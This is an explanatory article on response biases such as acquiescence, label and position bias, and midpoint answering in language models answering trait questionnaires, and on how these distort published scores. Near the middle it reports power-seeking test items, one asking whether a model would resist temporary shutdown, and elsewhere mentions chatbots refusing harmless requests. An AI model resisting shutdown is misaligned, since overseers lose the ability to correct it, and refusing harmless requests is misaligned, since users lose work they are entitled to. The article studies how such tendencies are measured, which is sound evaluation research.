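# Response biases in language models answering trait questionnaires

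## How do a language model's answers become a trait score?

A trait questionnaire is a list of short statements, each with a set of possible answers, used to score a lasting tendency such as anxiety, honesty or appetite for risk. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the scores as descriptions of the models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They use "trait" to mean a regular pattern in a model's output, with no claim about an inner state.

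Some of that pattern comes from response biases, which are systematic tendencies in answering that are unrelated to the trait. A model may agree with whatever it reads, give the answer that makes it look good, tend to choose option A, or decline to choose. These biases can enter at several points between the question and the published score, which are easiest to see by following a single statement through the process.

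### From the item to an answer

Each statement or question in a questionnaire is called an item. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses two items, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", to illustrate the measurement of neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and distress. The respondent answers on a Likert scale, a row of ordered answers that here runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first item is forward-keyed, which means that agreement counts towards neuroticism, and the second is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement counts against it.

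To give a questionnaire item to a language model, a researcher has to write a prompt around it. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) puts an introduction before each item and the permitted answers after it. In one version, the model rates how accurately the statement describes the respondent, from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate"; in another, it rates agreement from A to E. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) includes a prompt for a ten-item personality test that lists five phrases, from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", without numbers or letters, and states that any other word makes the reply invalid. Many researchers also put every item in a fresh conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next.

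The instruction and the option symbols can affect a model's answers more than the wording of the items does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found this in most of the 13 small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) they tested. They gave the models two personality questionnaires in many equivalent versions, rewording the items, rewording the instruction, and swapping the option symbols among 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and an arbitrary x1–x5. On average, answers to two equivalent versions differed by between half a step and a full step on the five-point scale. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in the big commercial systems.

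### Three ways to read the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The researcher can therefore skip the writing and look at the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" at the place where the answer belongs. Serapio-García and colleagues rank them and take the highest. It is also possible to keep the whole distribution and compute an expected answer,

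$$\bar{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$. Suppose a model puts 0.1 on "2", 0.2 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.1 on "5". The first method records a 4 and the second a 3.7.

A second approach lets the model write but restricts what it can write. Meyer and colleagues ran their open-weight models with software that blocks everything except a permitted answer. Commercial models do not generally allow this, so for those they asked for only the answer and searched the reply for it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) requested replies in JSON, a fixed format that a program can read. It put each item to each model 30 times and averaged the answers.

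The remaining option is free text. The model replies in its own words, and a second step assigns the reply to one of the answers. Another language model often does this sorting. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the judge is a version of Claude, whose instructions name the worrying tendency and the answer that would reveal it. Simple text search is a poor substitute. When Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared methods for sorting free replies to opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, string matching got 55% right and a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled replies got 99%.

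The three approaches often gave different answers in 2024. Wang and colleagues compared the most likely first token with the text that the same model went on to write. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, the two disagreed on 66% of opinion questions under the loosest instruction. The mismatch fell to 13% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The two disagree partly because a reply that opens with "Sure" or an apology has no answer in its first token, so the probabilities at that point are a poor guide to the choice that follows.

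Two later results suggest that the format of the reply matters a great deal. Contreras found that the average of sampled replies and the probability-weighted score correlated at 0.999 in the seven models that exposed their probabilities. By contrast, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found large differences between methods when they had ten open-weight models simulate the answers of human voters. They presented the options as words or as letters, in the original or the reversed order, and measured how consistent each model's answers remained, using Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Among their largest models, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for a restricted reply and 0.76 for free text classified afterwards. Simulating a voter is a different task from describing oneself, but researchers who use bare first-token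 probabilities should probably expect the options' labels and order to affect their results more.

### Recoding and averaging

A trait score is the mean of the model's answers to the items for that trait, recoded so that a higher number always means more of the trait. For neuroticism, a 4 on "I worry about things" stays a 4. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less neuroticism, so on a 1 to 5 scale the answer is subtracted from 6 and a 4 becomes a 2. To handle other answer ranges, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) rescales every answer to between 0 and 100, then replaces a reverse-keyed answer $q$ with $100 - q$.

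| "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | "I keep my cool", recoded | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The last four rows all end in a 3, which a reader would interpret as moderate neuroticism. That may be right for the respondent who answered 3 to both items. The model that answered 4 to both agreed that it worries and that it keeps its cool. A person could mean both answers, since many worriers are calm in a crisis, and two items are not enough to rule that out. But a model that answers 4 to every statement would produce the same row.

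Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested, including one with about 30 billion parameters, gave the same number to all 300 items of a personality inventory. The neuroticism part of that inventory has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a model that answers 4 throughout scores (33 × 4 + 27 × 2) / 60 = 3.1, and one that answers 5 throughout scores 3.2. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, the same two models would score 4 and 5 and look neurotic. The score of a model that ignores the content therefore depends on how many items are reverse-keyed. Comparing answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can separate the habit of repeating one answer from the trait, provided that the scale has enough of both.

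### Four biases

A model that answers 4 to everything shows acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The tendency to disagree regardless of content is called nay-saying.

Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes the respondent look good. Suppose a model answers 1 to "I worry about things" and 5 to "I keep my cool" because calm is an attractive quality. Recoding the second answer as 1 gives a neuroticism score of 1. The reverse-keyed item doesn't reveal the bias, because the flattering answer is low on one item and high on the other, and a respondent who really is calm would give the same answers.

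A model may also favour an option for its place in the list (position bias) or for the letter or number attached to it (label bias). *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from a science quiz that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, picks A whether A is "heat", "electrical", "solar" or "light". This test can't show whether the model favours the letter or the first place, because A always comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moves correct answers between positions and can't separate the two biases either. On a Likert scale where "Agree strongly" always comes last, a model that favours the last option will look acquiescent.

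Refusal is any reply that picks none of the offered options. Asked whether it worries about things, a model may write that as an AI it has no feelings, which leaves the researcher with no number to record. Wang and colleagues found refusal common in the models of the time. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51% of opinion questions, counting the times it chose an explicit "Refused" option. How often refusal appears depends on how the researcher reads the answer. Software that permits only the digits 1 to 5 will get a digit from every model, even one that would otherwise have refused.

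### Cronbach's alpha

The usual evidence that a scale hangs together is Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. It is a measure of internal consistency, that is, of how strongly the items of a scale move together: whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. In its standardised form, for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ after recoding,

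$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}} .$$

Cronbach's alpha is 0 when items are unrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that recommendations for an acceptable value range from 0.70 to 0.95. They also warn that alpha rises with the length of the test. For items with an average correlation of 0.30, the formula gives an alpha of 0.81 with ten items and 0.93 with thirty.

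Alpha can be high even when the items measure more than one trait. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, recounts an example from the psychologist Jose Cortina in which the items cover three independent dimensions. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18, although the dimensions remain just as independent. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, a critique of how psychologists build scales, cites a review that found alpha was nevertheless often the only evidence researchers offered.

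With language models, a worse problem is that response bias alone can produce a high alpha. Alpha needs variation between respondents, which researchers get by treating each model as one respondent or by running one model under many different prompts. If three models answer a scale with only forward-keyed items, and the first answers 2 to everything, the second 3 and the third 5, every item correlates perfectly with every other. Alpha is then 1, although no model has responded to the content of the statements. Meyer and colleagues found something close to this in real data. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha across their models was between 0.85 and 0.96, and they attribute the agreement between items to response bias.

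Contreras used a questionnaire whose items describe things chatbots actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The items form five scales with alphas of 0.93 or more. As an outside check, Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary output on the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's own score and its human ratings was 0.09, whereas a perfect questionnaire could have reached about 0.55 to 0.78 given the noise in the ratings. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but its interval included zero. Items that move together show that something systematic is producing the answers, but other evidence is needed to identify it.

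### The instruments and what rests on them

Most of the research uses inventories of the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items and comes in shorter and revised versions. The IPIP-NEO-300, on which five models gave one answer throughout, is a free questionnaire with 60 items for each trait.

HEXACO is a rival system with six traits. The added trait, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and is the closest that standard personality tests come to measuring whether a respondent would cheat. The Short Dark Triad measures roughly opposite traits, with scales for Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others), narcissism and psychopathy.

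Most tests for power-seeking use a different format, in which an item describes a situation and offers two courses of action, one of which gains or keeps power. In an example from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a government agency lets the model choose between writing new policies from scratch and analysing data for existing ones. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the power-seeking choice. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the 998 power-seeking items in one widely used collection, written by language models, offer between two and seven options.

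People draw practical conclusions from such numbers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) build profiles of how models handle risk, use them to compare model generations, and propose using them to predict behaviour. They report that the leading models of 2026 are more consistent and more risk-neutral than older ones. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the probabilities of power-seeking answers to forecast how often a model will give such answers across tens of thousands of queries. A developer or regulator could reasonably find a low score reassuring and see a falling score as progress.

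The score measures a trait only if it comes from the content of the options. In one item that Jones and colleagues print, the model must say what it would do if a change required its temporary shutdown, and option A is to resist. A model that tends to pick A would appear to resist shutdown on that item, and to accept it if the options were swapped. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* calculates that, across the whole model-written collection, a model that always picks the first label gives the power-seeking answer 37.7% of the time.

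## Do language models agree with statements whatever they say?

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, was a known problem in surveys of people long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. Across seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which looks for the same bias in models, cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect averages about 10%. People guess "agree" much more often than "disagree" even when they hear no questions and have to guess which answers an experimenter is imagining.

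Psychologists usually explain acquiescence by personality, since some people are agreeable in general and carry this over to questionnaires. Sociologists point to status, since respondents may defer to a researcher who seems to rank above them. Another explanation is effort. Most people first look for reasons to accept an assertion, and a tired respondent may stop before reaching the reasons against it. People also acquiesce more consistently on agree/disagree questions, where the correlation between one set of questions and another is 0.34, than on yes/no questions, where it is 0.16.

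It was reasonable to expect language models to share some of people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, even though models don't get tired and it isn't obvious that they defer to anyone. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train the chat versions to give replies that people rate highly.

### Early signs of yes-saying

The first results suggested that language models tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

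The answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can show how strong such a habit is. Suppose a model's position on a trait is $T$, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model adds $b$ to every answer regardless of the item. A forward-keyed item then gives $T + b$. On a reverse-keyed item the model answers $6 - T + b$, which recoding turns into $T - b$. The gap between the two kinds of item is

$$(T + b) - (T - b) = 2b .$$

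The gap is twice the bias in a single answer, so a gap of 1.5 points would mean that each answer is 0.75 points too high. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, that bias would turn a true score of 3 into 3.75.

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reports a bias towards "yes" on a task with correct answers. The researchers showed two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times whether each was grammatically correct in English. A perfect respondent would say yes half the time, but the models said yes in 74.7% of replies (60.0% for the older GPT-3, 89.1% for the newer one and 75% for ChatGPT). The newer GPT-3 almost always said yes, even to ungrammatical sentences. When the researchers counted only each model's most frequent reply to each sentence, the share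 of yes replies rose to 85.0%, so randomness in the replies had hidden some of the bias.

Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences and did well on both kinds. But they pressed C for correct or N for not correct, so their answers are not quite comparable to a model's "yes" or "no". The researchers also never asked whether a sentence was ungrammatical, so their results can't distinguish a model biased toward "yes" from one that finds most sentences acceptable.

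Dentella and colleagues offer two explanations and call both speculation. Models may default to "yes" when the answer is unclear, or they may reflect training text in which grammatical English vastly outnumbers ungrammatical English. Some results in *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models* fit the first explanation. In that study, seven models available in October 2023 judged whether strings of letters were real words. In English, every model correctly rejected at least 85% of the invented words. In Spanish, Mistral-7B rejected none of them, the smallest Llama 2 rejected 7% and GPT-4 rejected 82%, while all seven accepted nearly all the real words. The models were more likely to say yes where they knew less. If that generalises, trait questionnaires should be especially prone to this bias, because it is unclear what a model could know that would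 settle whether it worries about things.

### Rewording survey questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used a test closer to ordinary surveys. They chose 176 two-option questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults and rewrote each one to suggest its first option. One question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The rewritten version began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested "more united", with "Yes" as option A. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times, and the researchers measured how much more often the models answered A after the rewrite.

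Six of the nine models shifted significantly towards agreement, and the shift didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. It was 1.9 percentage points for the smallest Llama 2 base model (one trained only to continue text), 5.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.5 for Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 that another developer had trained to follow instructions. The middle-sized base model shifted 11.9 points towards disagreement, and the two smaller Llama 2 chat models didn't shift significantly.

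A majority therefore showed acquiescence, but in the same paper, misspellings that don't change people's answers also changed the models' answers, sometimes by more than the leading question did. With scrambled letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option up to 28.7 points less often. Since misspellings can cause a shift that large, a 5.5-point shift after a question is reworded is weak evidence of a habit of agreeing.

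A second, perhaps more informative, test in the paper used forty pairs of questions that asked whether something was acceptable and whether it should be forbidden, with "Yes" as option A in both. The two questions are roughly opposites, so a consistent respondent would answer "Yes" half the time. The average shifts that Tjuatja and colleagues report imply a "Yes" share of about 80% for the smallest Llama 2 base model, 78% for the middle one and 71% for the largest. These models were either saying that the same things were acceptable and should be forbidden, or picking option A whatever the question. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the share works out at about 37%. People also lean towards "No" on such pairs, since they are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.

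### A bias towards the word "no"?

Braun suspected that the phrase "wouldn't you agree" had made the acquiescence result hard to interpret, because it is not always clear whether "yes" or "no" signals agreement with a negative question. His study put each question in five forms. The neutral form offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause in a contract. Another form asked whether the clause was valid, and the other three began with "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" or "Do you disagree", followed by "that this clause is valid?" The questions came from nine sets of legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, and the five models dated from 2024 and January 2025.

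The table gives the English counts, out of 3,394 questions per form. Option A is the one the reworded questions put forward, and option B is the alternative.

| Model | Neutral form: B | "Is it…?": No | "Do you agree…?": No | "Don't you agree…?": No | "Do you disagree…?": No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 862 | 1,390 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 1,714 | 734 |
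| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 691 | 1,605 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 1,975 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,790 | 1,476 |

Switching from the neutral form to a plain yes/no question raised the number of B-type answers in every model, by 31% to 203%, whereas acquiescence would have lowered it. In the "disagree" form, "No" means that the model accepts option A, but four of the five models still answered "No" more often than they had chosen B in the neutral form. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" and are not biased towards either agreeing or disagreeing.

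The final column doesn't support this conclusion, because it needs a different comparison. A model that kept to its neutral answers would say "No" to the "disagree" form once for every A it had chosen. Llama-3.1-8B would have said "No" 2,915 times, but it did so 1,390 times. All five models said "No" less often than their neutral answers would predict. So every rewording, including the "disagree" form, moved the models towards option B.

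A preference for the word "No" can also be tested without the neutral form. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" call for opposite answers, so a consistent model answers "No" to exactly one of them. A preference for "No" would push its share of answers across the pair above 50%. From the counts in the table, four of the five models answered "No" less than half the time (37% for Llama-3.1-8B, 40% for Mistral, 36% for Gemma and 35% for Llama-3.3-70B), and GPT-4o was close to even at 51%.

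The neutral form was a poor baseline. On 1,246 questions about whether a clause caps a party's liability, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Cap" 1,241 times, although only half of the clauses had a cap. Its accuracy was 50% with the neutral form, 80% with the plain yes/no question and 86% with "Do you agree". Many of the extra "No" answers therefore corrected an earlier bias towards "Cap", which was also the first option listed.

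Even within this one model, the preferred word changed with the task, so a single overall figure would hide the difference. Across the "agree" and "disagree" forms, Llama-3.1-8B answered "No" 61% of the time when asked about liability caps and 22% of the time when asked whether a sentence defines a term.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In the plain yes/no form, the change in "No" answers ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish. But each of these languages had only one set of texts, so the effects of language and task cannot be separated. The study also used only one prompt for each form and only legal texts, so it is unclear how far the results apply to statements about oneself. Although the preference for "no" is not well established, the effect of wording is, since nearly all the differences between forms were statistically significant.

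### Agreement, words and numbers

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from treating several habits as one. A model might agree with any statement it is given, favour the word "yes" or "no", or favour high numbers on a rating scale. Most questionnaires don't distinguish these habits, because the answer that agrees is also "yes" or 5. Researchers can distinguish them only by varying the question or reversing the scale. The next table shows how a model with only one of these habits would respond to the statement that a clause is valid.

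| Habit | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" | Rating where 5 means agree | Rating where 5 means disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the statement | Yes | No | 5 | 1 |
| Rejects the statement | No | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Favours "yes" | Yes | Yes | no effect | no effect |
| Favours "no" | No | No | no effect | no effect |
| Favours high numbers | no effect | no effect | 5 | 5 |

None of Braun's five models gave a majority of "No" answers to both English forms. Llama-3.3-70B came closest to the pattern for rejecting the statement, answering "No" to 62% of the "agree" questions and "Yes" to 92% of the "disagree" questions. Mistral-Small-24B was similar, at 58% and 78%. Gemma and the small Llama gave more "Yes" than "No" answers to both forms. The answer "Yes, I disagree" is still ambiguous, since a model may give it because it is biased toward the word "Yes" or because it goes along with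 whatever attitude the question suggests.

The double agreement that Sühr and colleagues found has a similar problem. Reverse-keyed items reverse the content of the statement but not the response scale. If 5 always means agreement, a model biased toward the number 5 produces the same gap as one biased toward agreeing. To tell these biases apart, researchers have to reverse the numbers on the scale for some of the items. Schwager and colleagues found that small models' answers change when letters or Roman numerals replace the digits, which suggests that the symbols matter.

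The grammar study used only one form of question, so it can show that a model says "yes" too often but not why. Tjuatja and colleagues kept the suggested answer first in both the original and rewritten survey questions, so a constant bias toward the first option cancels out. But their comparison can't separate a tendency to agree from a bias toward the word "yes", because the word appears only in the rewritten questions. These results contradict each other less directly than their headlines suggest, because the studies used different models and each measured a different mixture of biases.

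*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the yes-no bias in models' answers to moral questions into stance, position, word and verdict components.

### What newer models do

Later results don't show a general habit of agreeing. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instruction. All seven disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. The options ran from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree", so the models didn't favour high numbers either.

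This rules out a strong bias towards agreement, but not a mild one. The larger models in the study gave left-leaning and libertarian answers, and a respondent with such views will reject many of the test's propositions on their merits, so a model could have a small bias towards agreement and still disagree with most of them. Gurgurov and colleagues were checking that the models did not repeat one answer, rather than measuring a bias towards agreement, and they had no reversed versions of the propositions to compare.

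Meyer and colleagues (2026) used the reversed items in personality questionnaires to test 56 models and found that some were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Correcting for this bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

### The middle and the ends of the scale

A model can also favour the neutral option, which is called midpoint answering, or the two ends of the scale, which is called extreme answering.

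Tjuatja and colleagues tested older models on 126 survey questions, with and without a middle option. When the middle option was removed, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the mild options on either side 25 points more often, and the largest Llama 2 chat model chose them 26 points more often. People are expected to shift in this direction too, since they can no longer choose the middle. The three Llama 2 base models shifted much less, by between −3 and 12 points, which suggests that the chat models had been choosing the middle option much more often. Adding an explicit "don't know" option did not reduce any model's use of the middle option by as much as 5 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the middle 12 points more often.

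These habits distort a score differently from acquiescence. Suppose that a model multiplies its distance from the midpoint by $s$, where $s$ is below 1 for a model that prefers the middle and above 1 for one that prefers the ends. A forward-keyed item gives

$$3 + s(T - 3) .$$

The answer to a reverse-keyed item is $3 - s(T - 3)$, and subtracting it from 6 gives $3 + s(T - 3)$, the same score as on a forward-keyed item. The gap that would indicate acquiescence is therefore zero. With $s = 0.5$, a model whose position is 4 scores 3.5 on both kinds of item, and one whose position is 2 scores 2.5. Both models look more moderate than they are, and adding reverse-keyed items does not help detect this.

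## What does reverse keying reveal and correct?

Reverse-keyed items can reveal that a model shifts every answer in the same direction, but not that it keeps to the middle of the scale. Meyer and colleagues estimated the size of that shift separately from the trait.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Their formula treats an answer as a sum of parts:

$$\text{answer} = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \text{noise}$$

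Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and $\theta$ is the respondent's true position on the trait. The sign $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so an unbiased respondent one point above the midpoint answers 4 to the first kind and 2 to the second. The bias $b$ is the amount the respondent adds to every answer, whatever the item says, and is negative for a respondent who leans towards the bottom of the scale. The noise is whatever else affects a single answer, and it mostly averages out over many items.

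Let $F$ be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding. Leaving out the noise,

$$F = \theta + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b .$$

The difference $F - R = 2(\theta - m)$ contains no bias, and the sum $F + R = 2m + 2b$ contains no trait. Rearranging gives an estimate of each:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m .$$

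Suppose a fairly calm respondent, with a neuroticism of $\theta = 2$, adds a point to every answer, so $b = 1$. The forward-keyed answers average 3 and the reverse-keyed answers average 5. Half the difference is −1, which correctly puts the trait one point below the scale's midpoint of 3, at 2. Half the sum is 4, one point above the midpoint, which correctly puts the bias at 1.

An ordinary trait score needs neither estimate, since it is just the average after recoding. Recoding turns $R$ into $2m - R = \theta - b$. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

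$$(1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b .$$

For the respondent in the example, the score depends heavily on the questionnaire:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Weight on the bias | Neuroticism score (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 3 |
| 25% | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

When a scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, acquiescence cancels out of the score without having to be measured. Every scale and subscale of the BFI-2, a revised version of the Big Five Inventory, is balanced this way for that reason. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out that balancing protects only the scale scores. To model answers to individual items, the researchers still had to include a variable for acquiescence.

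The cancellation fails when answers would have to go past the end of the scale. Suppose the respondent is calmer, with $\theta = 1.5$ and the same bias of 1. The forward-keyed answers average 2.5, but the reverse-keyed answers should average 5.5 and can only reach 5. The estimates are 1.75 for the trait and 0.75 for the bias, and the ordinary score on a balanced scale is also 1.75. The first example was already at the limit, because an average of 5 requires a 5 on every reverse-keyed item. The correction is therefore least reliable for models that combine an extreme trait level with a strong bias.

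Socially desirable responding passes through the correction untouched, because the formula counts it as part of $\theta$.

### Fifty-six models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 measures of risk-taking to 46 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. All had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation and set the models to always give their most probable reply, so each model gave one answer per item. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people on the personality questionnaire and 1,507 people on the risk measures.

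Some of the risk measures are tasks, such as choosing between two gambles, and contain no statements to agree with. The formula still applies if $k$ records which choice counts as risky. If the risky gamble comes first in only some of the problems, a habit of choosing the first option leads to the risky choice in those problems and the safer choice in the rest.

In the human data, the averages $F$ and $R$ were negatively correlated, at −0.69 to −0.82 depending on the Big Five trait. For example, people who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool. Across the models, the correlation was positive, at +0.61 to +0.81. Models that gave higher answers to the forward-keyed items also tended to give higher answers to the reverse-keyed items.

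This correlation shows how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, and have variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2} .$$

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. The observed correlations imply that bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Noise in the answers pulls both figures towards 50%, so the true gap may be slightly wider. This effect should be small because each trait had at least 24 items of each kind. The bias was weaker in more capable models, but it did not disappear.

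### Consistency falls as balance improves

Across the 29 measures that Meyer and colleagues used, the average correlation between items fell almost in a straight line as the share of reverse-keyed items rose ($r = -0.95$, 95% interval −0.98 to −0.90). The correlation averaged 0.61 on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items and was close to zero on balanced ones. Cronbach's alpha was negative on some of the balanced measures, as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

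The formula explains this. Two items keyed the same way share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. For two items keyed in opposite directions it is $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ after recoding. Averaged over all the pairs in a balanced scale of $n$ items, the covariance is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 - \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n-1} .$$

With ten items, alpha is negative if the variance of the bias is more than nine times that of the trait. A group of respondents with a bias share above 90% can therefore produce a negative alpha even on a sensible questionnaire.

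In people, the link between reverse keying and consistency was much weaker, at −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed measures and more consistent on balanced ones, as expected if traits explain most of the differences between people. A researcher who tried to improve a questionnaire for language models by dropping the items that lower alpha would probably drop the reverse-keyed ones, which protect against bias.

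The pattern held when the researchers repeated the test on the open-weight models under ten conditions, which varied whether earlier items were visible, whether answers were written or taken from token probabilities, and whether the answer scale was reversed. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09. The researchers tested the commercial models only in the main condition, so it is less certain that the pattern is as stable for them.

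### Two profiles of the same model

If the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items both measure the trait, scores from the two sets should match. For the calm respondent in the earlier example, the scores are 3 and 1. Anyone who picks the items can therefore choose, within limits, whether a model looks anxious or calm.

Meyer and colleagues compared the two profiles on the 14 measures that had enough items of both kinds. Their index of average bias, which is 0 when the two profiles coincide, ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models. Commercial models averaged 0.23 and open-weight models 0.48. The two profiles differed clearly even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality measures (0.30), perhaps because training data contains more about personality tests and how people answer them.

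The figure for people was 0.09, but this comparison is unfair to the models. Each model's profile comes from its own answers, whereas the human profile averages over everyone in the sample. If half the people lean towards agreement and half towards disagreement, their biases cancel in the average. In *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian school students, the average on an acquiescence index was 2.95, where 3 means no bias. But the standard deviation was 0.37, so many students leaned noticeably one way or the other. The correlations between $F$ and $R$ don't have this problem, because they use each person's own answers.

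### What the bias share means for a score

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models and is a poor guide to how wrong any one model's score is. If every model added one point to every answer, the share would be zero because the models would not differ in bias, yet every score on a forward-keyed scale would be a point too high. The share can also be large when the biases are small, if the models have similar traits.

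Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families on a Big Five questionnaire and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. That figure is a share of all the variation in scores, whereas Meyer and colleagues' percentage is a share of only the variation between models. When models differ so little, even a modest bias can account for most of the variation between them. Part of the contrast between models and people may therefore come from people having more varied personalities.

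Bias's share of the differences in published scores depends on the questionnaire, because the final score multiplies the bias by $1 - 2p$, so it isn't necessarily 81–90%. The next table applies the formula, ignoring noise, to a bias share of 85%, typical of the models, and one of 12%, typical of people.

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score differences due to bias, models | Score differences due to bias, people |
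|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 12% |
| 25% | 59% | 3% |
| 40% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

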